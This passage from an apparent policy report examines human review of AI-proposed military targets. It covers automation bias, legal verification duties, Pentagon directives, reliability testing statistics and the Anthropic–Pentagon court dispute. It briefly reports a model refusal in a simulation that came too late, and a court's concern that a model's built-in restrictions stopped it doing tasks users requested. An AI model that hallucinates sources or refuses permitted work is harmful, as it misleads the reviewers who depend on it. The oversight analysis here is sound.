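The third and fourth scenarios differ only in how much attention the second reviewer pays. Hiding the first reviewer's approval until the second has decided could help, since even a robot's random agreement made people more confident.

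Reviewers also reject correct proposals. If two independent reviewers each wrongly reject 5 per cent of the 950 correct ones, together they discard about 93 correct proposals while removing about 45 wrong ones. A commander may think this worthwhile for a list of targets but not for a search, where each rejected alert could be a real vehicle.

### Ways to improve detection

One option is to show reviewers the original evidence before the model's conclusion. An analyst would watch the video or read the intercepted message before seeing the model's label, "army depot". The experiments support this only indirectly. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often when they had less time and an important feature of the aircraft was completely hidden. Holbrook's participants, who could no longer see the symbol, deferred to the AI far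 more often than the cadets did, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the missing evidence alone.

Another option is to make people record their own judgement before they see the advice. All three studies did this, and many people still deferred to the advice, so the measure isn't enough by itself. None of the studies had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much recording a judgement helped. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance, but the task was planning healthy meals. Recording a first judgement also lets a unit count how often its analysts reverse themselves and check whether the reversals were right.

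Supervisors could measure detection directly by planting 50 proposals they know to be wrong in a training list. If a reviewer caught 35, the true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably lie between about 56 and 81 per cent. The planted errors would have to include difficult ones, such as an outdated record, because a test with only obvious mistakes would overstate the detection rate. In live work, software would also have to remove every planted target before the list went any further. Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because the tool would no longer appear to be always right, but none of these military studies tested that.

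Training has the most direct evidence, though it is still weak. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends it alongside better design and procedures. After adjustment, wrong advice misled cadets about 10 percentage points less often than the public, and training could explain all, some or none of that gap. In Horowitz and Kahn's data, people with a little knowledge of AI changed their answers most often. If that knowledge was the cause, a short introduction to AI could do harm. Practice in finding a particular tool's errors seems more promising than a general lecture, though the studies don't compare the two.

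### How far the results carry over to combat

These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a real headquarters, where the detection rate could be higher or lower. Experienced analysts know their equipment and their area, and the possibility of killing someone may make them more careful. But they may also be tired, short of time and under pressure to produce more targets. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was difficult but not particularly stressful.

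Another difference probably makes the experiments overstate how often people catch errors. The advice in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, so participants encountered errors often. A tool in service might be wrong in 5 per cent of cases or fewer, and the earlier research on consistently accurate automation suggests that people would then check less carefully. They could catch a smaller share of the errors even though the tool made fewer of them.

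The aircraft experiment also measured only errors of commission. Participants always answered before they saw the advice, so it couldn't show how often people overlook something because the software doesn't flag it. On a drone mission, such oversights would include trucks that the detector misses and the analyst never looks for.

None of the advice came from a language model, either. The AI gave a friend-or-enemy label or a brief opinion, whereas a language model can give a page of plausible reasons. Those reasons might help people notice a weak argument, or they might make a wrong answer more convincing, and the experiments can't show which effect is stronger. Kahn and colleagues propose repeating their study with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, and they suggest laboratory experiments with whole teams.

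## What operators are required to check

Researchers told people in the experiments exactly what to judge, but in a drone unit the law of war, national directives and the unit's own procedures determine who has to check what. The law of war covers every attack, whatever software helped to prepare it. The main American directive on autonomy covers weapons but not the chatbots and target lists that inform their use. Rules of engagement, which set out when troops may use force, add further checks, but armed forces usually keep these rules secret.

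### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets the basic rule. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and they may not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

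Ukraine and the United Kingdom are parties to the treaty. The United States isn't, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions. Under the manual's 2023 update, commanders must presume that a person or object is civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a patrol under fire can check less than staff preparing a target list weeks ahead. The duty is the same whether an error comes from a person or a model. If a detector labels a van "military truck" and a second drone could film the van from the side in five minutes, a commander with no pressing reason to hurry would find it hard to justify a strike without that footage.

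### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, divides weapons by whether an operator must select the targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a specific group, but not a type of tank.

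A pilot who locks a drone on to one lorry is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the drone steers itself over the last kilometre. A crew that sends a drone to attack "vehicles on this road" is using an autonomous one. Just Security roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with having a human "in the loop". Having a human "on the loop" is closest to using what the Pentagon calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which a person can stop.

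A weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it gets. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The designers of both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous wording from 2012. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government said the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target may therefore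 satisfy the rule without seeing the vehicle the drone hits.

The UK's 2022 policy instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, is broader than the American directive because it covers AI throughout defence. It requires project teams to assess the risks and plan how people and the AI will work together, but the detailed checks depend on the system. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army professional-development site, compares such national wordings and offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine has not yet supplied any.

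Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed aircraft and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover a detector on a surveillance drone. On an ordinary reading, it also does not cover Maven's target lists or the chatbot behind the report on the Chinese ship. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, because the Pentagon's definition depends on what a system does and not on its physical form. That would close a gap, since an error in a target list can be as deadly as a weapon locking on to the wrong target. But it would be hard to decide which software to include, because even a program that only sorts reports by date influences which targets a commander sees first.

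The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. No revised text appears to be public, so the update is either late or unpublished. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so members of Congress could learn of one before the public does. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth, worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

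The same memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the associated guidance, which had set minimum practices for high-impact uses, including some that were not weapons. The White House ordered a replacement policy within 90 days.

### The checks in mission order

The table combines the law, the directive and published American targeting procedure. The evidence column describes what a careful reviewer would need, which is often more than the rules specify.

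| Check | Who does it | Evidence they should see | Model error it can catch | Mandatory for US forces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and settings before flight | Operator and mission planner | The order, a current map with the route, the height reference, the lost-link setting, the conditions in which the model was tested | The wrong hospital; a desert-trained detector used in snow | Training and approved use, yes, for weapons covered by the directive; the detailed checklist depends on the unit |
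| Monitoring and taking back control | Operator | Live video, the tracker's box, the state of the link | A lock that jumps from a lorry to a bus | Cancelling once an error is apparent, yes; constant watching, no general rule |
| Positive identification | Crew or analyst | The original image and an independent source | A civilian van with a military label | Usually, under the rules of engagement; the duty to verify always applies |
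| Vetting of the intelligence | Intelligence analysts | The dated source behind each claim | A hallucination or an outdated record | No |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Trained targeting staff, sometimes with civilian-harm specialists | Recent pictures of the surroundings, the weapon's effects, the time of day | People or a school that the model missed | Weighing the expected harm, yes; review by specialists, no |
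| Legal review | Military lawyer | The target file, its sources and the harm estimate | A protected site proposed as a target | For a new weapon, yes; for each strike, it depends on the operation |
| Decision to strike | Commander with the authority to approve it | The evidence, including doubts and gaps | A summary that left out a doubt | Yes, though for some weapons it may come before launch |
| Report afterwards | Crew, analysts and commander | Video, flight log, model version and original output | The same error on the next mission | Suspected violations of the law of war, yes; other model errors, no general public rule |

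### Before take-off and during the flight

Under Directive 3000.09, the military services must certify that operators have trained on a weapon's capabilities, and commanders must use the weapon in line with its testing and approval. An autonomous weapon may need a new senior review if its algorithm, target list or operating environment changes substantially. An operator can't tell from the screen whether the weapon is within its tested limits unless someone has supplied those limits, for example that engineers tested the detector only on summer pictures from above 100 metres.

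Some of the checking happens before the software reaches the unit. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires teams to treat AI-written code as unverified input, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must also look for logical errors and subtle bugs and keep a record of the models they used. A careful review could find that a table of object names is off by one line, but an operator in the field would see only a wrong label shown with high confidence.

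During the flight, the operator needs to know what the drone is doing and how to stop it. The directive requires an interface that clearly shows the system's status and has clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive doesn't limit how many drones one person may supervise. An operator with four video feeds could watch each for only a quarter of the time, and a target lock can jump to another vehicle in less than a second.

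If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A drone whose communications are jammed can't get that input, so it would have to break off. But its software must first detect the problem, which it can't do if its tracker has switched to a bus that registers as a good match for the target.

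In Ukraine, much of the checking happens before the drone locks onto a target, while the pilot still has live video. The check is useful only if the pilot can identify the vehicle from that distance, and jamming may force the pilot to lock on from farther away. Ukraine is also testing drones in Crimea that select targets themselves. With these, the human check would come earlier, when people choose the area and target type.

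### Identifying the target

A long-standing instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defines positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that the object of attack is a lawful military target. The instruction doesn't set a percentage for reasonable certainty, and a detector's confidence score can't provide one.

The earlier search over farmland shows how much more evidence a crew might need. The detector raised 585 alerts, of which 90, or 15 per cent, were right. Suppose a second source recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of other objects, and its errors are independent of the detector's. It would confirm 81 of the 90 real vehicles and about 25 of the 495 false alerts, so 77 per cent of the confirmed alerts would be right. Nearly a quarter would still be wrong because the search covered mostly civilian objects. A third independent source of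 the same quality would raise the correct share to 98 per cent.

In US doctrine, vetting is an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, and validation is a later check of whether the target fits the commander's aims, the law and the rules of engagement. A building wrongly recorded as a military headquarters can easily pass validation, because a headquarters is normally a lawful target, so vetting is more likely to find the mistake.

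The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV ran its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and predicts a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

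That change would alter what the reviewer has to do. A distracted reviewer delays an action if a person must start it, but lets the action continue if the software starts it and the person only monitors.

### Civilian harm and legal advice

Staff who estimate civilian harm determine how far a weapon's blast and fragments reach, which buildings stand within that distance and how many people are likely to be there. They can reduce the expected harm by choosing a smaller weapon, another angle of attack or a time when a market is closed. An AI model can count visible cars and people, but it can't see who is indoors, so a count of zero from one picture is weak evidence that a house is empty.

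Even a perfect estimate of the danger to people near a target may not reveal that the target itself has been misidentified. If the file lists a school as a barracks, staff may count the people inside as soldiers while carefully calculating the danger to the neighbours. Civilian-harm specialists are useful partly because they study how people actually use an area.

Few civilian-harm specialists remain after Hegseth's cuts. If the one specialist left at US Central Command worked a 12-hour shift on a list of 1,000 targets, each target would get 43 seconds. The former team of ten would have had a little over seven minutes for each, enough to look at a recent picture and a map but not to investigate much. The new targeting doctrine expands its material on civilian harm, but applying it still requires staff.

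Lawyers carry out two different reviews. Before a type of weapon enters service, a weapon review determines whether it is lawful at all. A lawyer advising on a strike assesses whether a particular attack on a particular target is lawful. Approving a drone's guidance system in the first review doesn't establish whether a given target is a school. Lawyers at a headquarters rarely collect intelligence themselves, so they may miss a false entry unless they ask for the source and its date.

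Hegseth has shortened at least one kind of weapon review. His memo of 28 September 2026 sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, starting once the lawyers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Delay can be deadly when enemy drones are attacking a base, but if only a refusal needs a signed explanation, a busy official will find it easier to approve.

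### Reporting mistakes afterwards

US personnel must report incidents that may involve a violation of the law of war, but many model errors would not meet that threshold. The false report on the Chinese ship led to no attack because officials found the mistake in time, and a detector that labels a tractor a tank causes no harm if the analyst dismisses the alert. Units could use these near misses to learn how a model fails before an error causes harm, but no public rule requires them to count near misses.

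NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to cover detecting, analysing and repairing malfunctions. The term doesn't appear anywhere else in the public text, so the definition creates no duty by itself. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, which may create such a duty.

In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Those principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. The office that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February.

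In the survey, some project officials couldn't say who would notice if a model became less accurate in the field. The survey covers ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so it can't show how common these gaps are.

Ukrainian drone units upload video of their strikes, and confirmed hits earn them points they can exchange for equipment. This gives the armed forces a large record of what drones hit. But crews have much less reason to submit video of a wrong target, so the record probably understates mistakes.

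### How much time a reviewer has

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in a day without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes for each target. An official attributed a rate of 5,000 targets a day to Maven with Claude, which would leave the same twenty teams less than six minutes for each.

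Suppose a proper review takes 38 minutes per target: 5 to trace the sources, 5 to examine a recent picture, 15 to map the surroundings and estimate civilian harm, 10 for legal advice and 3 for the commander's decision. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would then take 27 teams working around the clock, or 53 teams working 12 hours each. These durations are invented, and a difficult target could take days.

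The limit is tightest for targets that appear during the fighting. Staff can review fixed buildings weeks in advance, and Central Command did review its list before the first day, so the 86-second figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the school in Minab. For fixed sites, it is more useful to know how many reviewers a command assigned and how long before the strike they started. If software speeds up drafting, a commander could use the time saved to check sources instead of shortening the review.

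Official policy favours speed. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force "across all components". Under the new targeting doctrine, AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Neither the announcement nor the doctrine sets a minimum time for human review, according to published accounts.

### Does a human check make an unreliable model acceptable?

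Anthropic and the Pentagon answered this question differently before their contract dispute reached the courts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. He accepted partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical for defence. He also listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the existing military uses of Claude. His position therefore depends heavily on the person between the model and the weapon.

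Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, replied that the same doubt applies to decision aids. A model that is too unreliable to choose a target alone is just as unreliable when it recommends one to a person. The person helps only by catching errors, and they catch fewer because of automation bias and time pressure.

A calculation supports her point. If a model makes errors in 10 per cent of its proposals and the reviewer catches half of them, 5 per cent of the proposals are still wrong after review. An unchecked model with a 5 per cent error rate would be just as accurate. If the reviewer caught 95 per cent of the errors, only 0.5 per cent of the proposals would remain wrong, and Amodei's distinction would matter a great deal in practice. In the experiments, catch rates varied widely with the task, and nobody has published one for Maven.

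Under Khlaaf's argument, some decision aids can still be less dangerous than others. A person can find an invented sentence by checking a summary against three short reports, but can do little to check 1,000 targets that come without sources. The consequences of errors also differ, since a mistake in a supply plan usually leaves time for correction.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice, so the new doctrine's interest in autonomous systems does not contradict the statement. The statement does not specify which decisions count as critical or how much evidence the human sees.

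The United States has also resisted making such a check an international rule. In UN negotiations on autonomous weapons, American and Russian delegates secured the removal of draft requirements that a person verify AI-selected targets and that the systems operate "predictably" and "reliably", according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which summarises a Washington Post report.

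Supporters of military AI point out that people misidentify targets too. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger's case for human judgment, begins with his platoon 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Software doesn't get tired or frightened. In the Vincennes case, the crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system. NSPM-11 likewise presents AI as a way to make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians.

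Whether AI reduces misidentification depends partly on what the model is allowed to do. For example, a crew might have 100 proposed targets, 10 of them wrong, and a model that can only flag possible errors. If it flags 6 of the 10 wrong targets and 9 of the 90 right ones, the crew has 15 cases to re-examine. This gives the crew a chance to prevent six mistakes but causes nine unnecessary delays. A model that proposes new targets can add mistakes, so the model that only flags errors is safer, provided the crew doesn't treat the lack of a flag on the other 85 as approval.

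### Company rules and the court cases

A company's usage rules can limit what a model does, but the Pentagon doesn't want those rules to limit military operations. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune (2026) reports that the company thought the Pentagon's last contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on either issue.

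An operator can't learn much from the public rules that OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to after the Vals AI test, because a government contract can contain different terms and the military may use an adapted version of the model. A refusal can stop some harmful requests, but it may come too late, as Opus 5.5's did in the Vals simulation.

NSPM-11 goes further than the contract policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the danger that a planning tool could stop working during an operation and get people killed. But a company that discovers a serious fault may also need the government's approval before it can restrict the model.

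The courts have so far disagreed about the Pentagon's response. In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban on Anthropic and the order barring military contractors from doing business with it, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

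On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* describes the majority's concern that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". The judges noted that restrictions built into the model had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

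Anthropic worries that a weapon will attack the wrong target, while the majority worried that one wouldn't fire when it should. Both are failures of reliability, and preventing one can make the other more likely. The ruling concerns the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier and doesn't establish that frontier models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

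## What testing can show about reliability

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, nobody can settle whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon without specifying the task, the conditions and the highest acceptable failure rate. Testing can then show whether the system stays below that rate, but it may take thousands of trials if failures are rare.

### What a reliability claim has to state

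The White House memorandum NSPM-11 defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended conditions. A detector that works on summer pictures but fails in snow could therefore be reliable without being robust.

A commander needs to know what task was tested, under what conditions, what counted as a failure, how often failures occurred and how uncertain that rate is. "The voice system is 99.8 per cent reliable" gives only the rate. A more useful claim, with invented figures, would be: "When trained operators gave standard commands through a headset beside running engines, the system sent the drone a wrong command in 4 of 2,000 cases. The true rate in those conditions is probably between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent."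 This claim does not cover untrained operators or a broken microphone.

A system's failure rate can change tenfold depending on what counts as a failure. Suppose a planner receives 1,000 orders and writes 50 faulty plans, and a validator stops 45 of them. The drone flies the other five, a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. But if every stopped plan also ends the mission, 50 missions fail, or 5 per cent. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 0.5 per cent rate, but a commander who needed the mission completed would also care about the 5 per cent rate.

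A single accuracy score for an AI platform also mixes easy tasks with hard ones. If a platform answers 9,900 routine supply questions with 10 errors and makes 100 target identifications with 20 errors, its overall accuracy is 99.7 per cent, even though one in five of its target identifications is wrong.

The acceptable error rate depends on how often people use the system. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that intelligence officials want Maven to support 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. At that pace, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce one wrong decision an hour on average, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce one about every four days.

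### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

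p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives the exact bounds, along with the flying time if each trial takes 20 minutes.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Flying time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 3 hours |
| 110 | 2.7% | 37 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 hours |

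The top two rows match DroneServer's ten successful real flights and its 110 simulated trials without a geofence violation. Even if those trials were independent, the real flights would be compatible with a failure rate of one in four. The true failure rates may be far lower, but tests of this size can't show that. A fleet of 50 drones flying five hours a day would need 400 days to complete the testing in the bottom row.

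A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n. If one of 3,000 trials fails, the test shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 630, and testers would need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000. They also can't keep restarting the count until they get a run without failures, because a system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 in a row and will pass by luck if given enough attempts.

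### Why repeated simulator scenes count for less

A simulator can run 3,000 flights overnight, but they may not be 3,000 independent trials. Suppose testers build 30 scenes and run each one 100 times. If the layout of a scene decides whether the drone succeeds, repeating the scene adds no information. The testers then have 30 independent trials, and if the drone never fails, they can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

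Usually the repeats add something, because the simulated wind or the model's answer varies. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials is

effective trials = (k × m) ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where *k* is the number of scenes, *m* is the number of runs per scene and ρ measures how alike the results within a scene are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 scenes, 100 runs each and ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 runs are worth about 144 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 2 per cent. A clean record doesn't reveal ρ, because every result is the same. Testers can estimate how alike the runs are from a measurement that does vary, such as how close the drone came to the hospital.

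Testers therefore usually learn more from new scenes than from extra runs of old ones. But even 3,000 different scenes test the drone only under conditions the simulator includes. If its designers left out overhead cables, no number of runs will show how the drone copes with them. Real flights can have the same weakness if they all take place over one field in good weather. A random sample of ordinary flights also doesn't measure what an enemy can do on purpose.

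### What language models add

A language model normally picks each fragment of its answer at random, weighted by probability, so the same order can produce a correct plan one time and a wrong one the next. Developers can make the model always pick the most likely fragment, but small differences in how a server does the arithmetic can still change the answer.

Two planners with the same failure rate may need different remedies. Suppose testers give each planner the same 100 orders, ten times each. Planner A makes the same mistakes on five orders every time and gets the rest right. Planner B gets each order wrong about once in 20 runs. Both fail in 5 per cent of runs. Running each order twice and comparing the plans would expose most of B's errors and none of A's. Testers who ran each order only once couldn't tell the planners apart.

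Letting people word commands freely makes the range of possible inputs much larger. A menu with Ameri and colleagues' 13 actions and nine addressees would allow 117 combinations, and testers could try them all. A person speaking freely can phrase each of those commands in countless ways, add conditions or change their mind halfway through, so testers can only try a sample. Recordings from exercises would make a better sample than orders invented at a desk, which may differ from what a tired crew says.

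Test results also go out of date when the developer changes the model. War on the Rocks cites HalluLens, a test of factual accuracy on which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short questions. Those results predate the current models, so they don't measure the ones now in Maven. Testers can rerun old cases after an update and examine the answers that changed, which takes less work than starting again. They could still miss a new weakness that none of the old cases covers, and the Vals AI test showed how much a model's behaviour can change between versions.

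Pentagon policy leaves little time for such testing. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. To fit 3,000 trials into that period, testers would have to run 100 a day. They could do that with written orders, but real flights would need a large test fleet, and the next model update might arrive a few months later.

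### From component tests to monitoring in use

No single test covers everything, so a sensible programme starts with cheap tests of the parts and ends with tests of the system in service. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is the main US rule for checking whether AI-enabled systems work in realistic conditions, and it contains most of these stages.

**Component tests** come first. For a detector, the manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set and adjust it with another. They share a third set with the testers, who withhold the fourth. If developers knew the final test pictures, they could tune the model to them, and the score would be a poor guide to its performance on new pictures. This independent fourth set must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Component tests can cover tens of thousands of pictures, but they can't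 reveal a mismatch between components, such as a planner that measures height from sea level and an autopilot that measures it from the take-off point.

**Simulation** can expose such a mismatch by running the whole chain from the spoken order to the flight. It also lets testers simulate a lost radio link or a drained battery without losing an aircraft. The manual requires them to check how accurately the simulation represents the system and its surroundings.

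**Flight tests** expose the drone to real wind, glare and vibration. Each flight is expensive, and testers learn most by flying in the conditions where they trust the simulator least. If the drone drifts 20 metres in a real gust but only 2 metres in a simulated one, they should discount the simulator's other results in wind.

Trials with real crews show whether people notice errors. Under the manual, testers evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves the conditions it can handle, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers can also plant faults, such as a plan with the wrong hospital on the map, and measure whether crews notice them.

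**Monitoring in use** continues the test after delivery. The manual calls for timely detection of changes in the incoming data and for ways to return to an earlier version if performance drops. A 2023 study by the US National Academies had already concluded that testing must continue as long as an AI system is in service. It found that the Air Force couldn't test AI nearly as rigorously as it tested other weapons, according to Federal News Network's *Study finds major shortcomings in Air Force processes to test AI technologies* (2023). Monitoring depends on someone checking what really happened, because the log may record a success even if a drone hit the wrong vehicle.

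The manual does not apply to generative AI, which is a large gap. It states that it will be updated once test procedures for such models mature, but the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, an official list with entries up to July 2026, still shows the December 2024 version. The manual therefore covers a typical detector on a drone but not a language model that summarises target files, even though it lists hallucinations among the hazards that test plans must consider.

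Other guidance covers the tests that developers run earlier. The Department of Defense issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and a guidebook for autonomous systems that September. The responsible office acknowledges on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging.

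NSPM-11 ordered standard test methods for AI in national security, due for review by 3 October 2026. The memorandum requires the methods to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. War on the Rocks criticises it for neither funding this kind of assurance nor naming an office to lead it.

### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads an independent office that assesses whether weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. The figures in the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a starting figure of 126. The office has lost about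 half its posts by the first starting figure and more by the second.

The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in one year. Some had finished testing, merged or ended, but the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The cuts to the office abolished its directorate for emerging technologies, though the office set up new cyber and space units. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons.

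The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise, and that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Their account is evidence of a higher risk, but GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the office missed.

The Pentagon's AI strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and it created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. He said of weapons buying in general, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A useful tool that arrives two years late can't help anyone in the meantime, and field use may reveal faults that a test range would not. But relying on field use works only if someone counts the faults. The strategy requires its AI projects to measure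 speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission, but it does not explicitly require an error rate.

The strongest criticism comes from Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the test office's last two directors before the cuts. *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* warns against losing experienced testers while the armed forces adopt AI faster. Schmidt and Guertin have reason to defend the office, but they also want it to modernise. War on the Rocks supports removing many old barriers but concludes that the Pentagon has nowhere near enough capacity to evaluate generative AI independently. It says the department relies on the vendors' own benchmarks.

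GAO has also found weaknesses in the Pentagon's test policies, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. For the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending, the policies mostly do not require early involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing or continuous user feedback. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. The Navy rejected one on user feedback because it considered its existing policy sufficient.

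The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which had three staff in February, is supposed to build trust through testing and monitoring. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department reported 378 uses of AI at that time. Three people could hardly test them all, so most of the work falls to the services and agencies. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the council where those bodies discuss shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 steps in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April 2026.

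Six officials in GAO's survey of ten AI projects said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in the field, according to KJZZ. That may be a good sign, since a team that has found risks is better placed than one that hasn't looked for them.

### Anduril's trials in 2025

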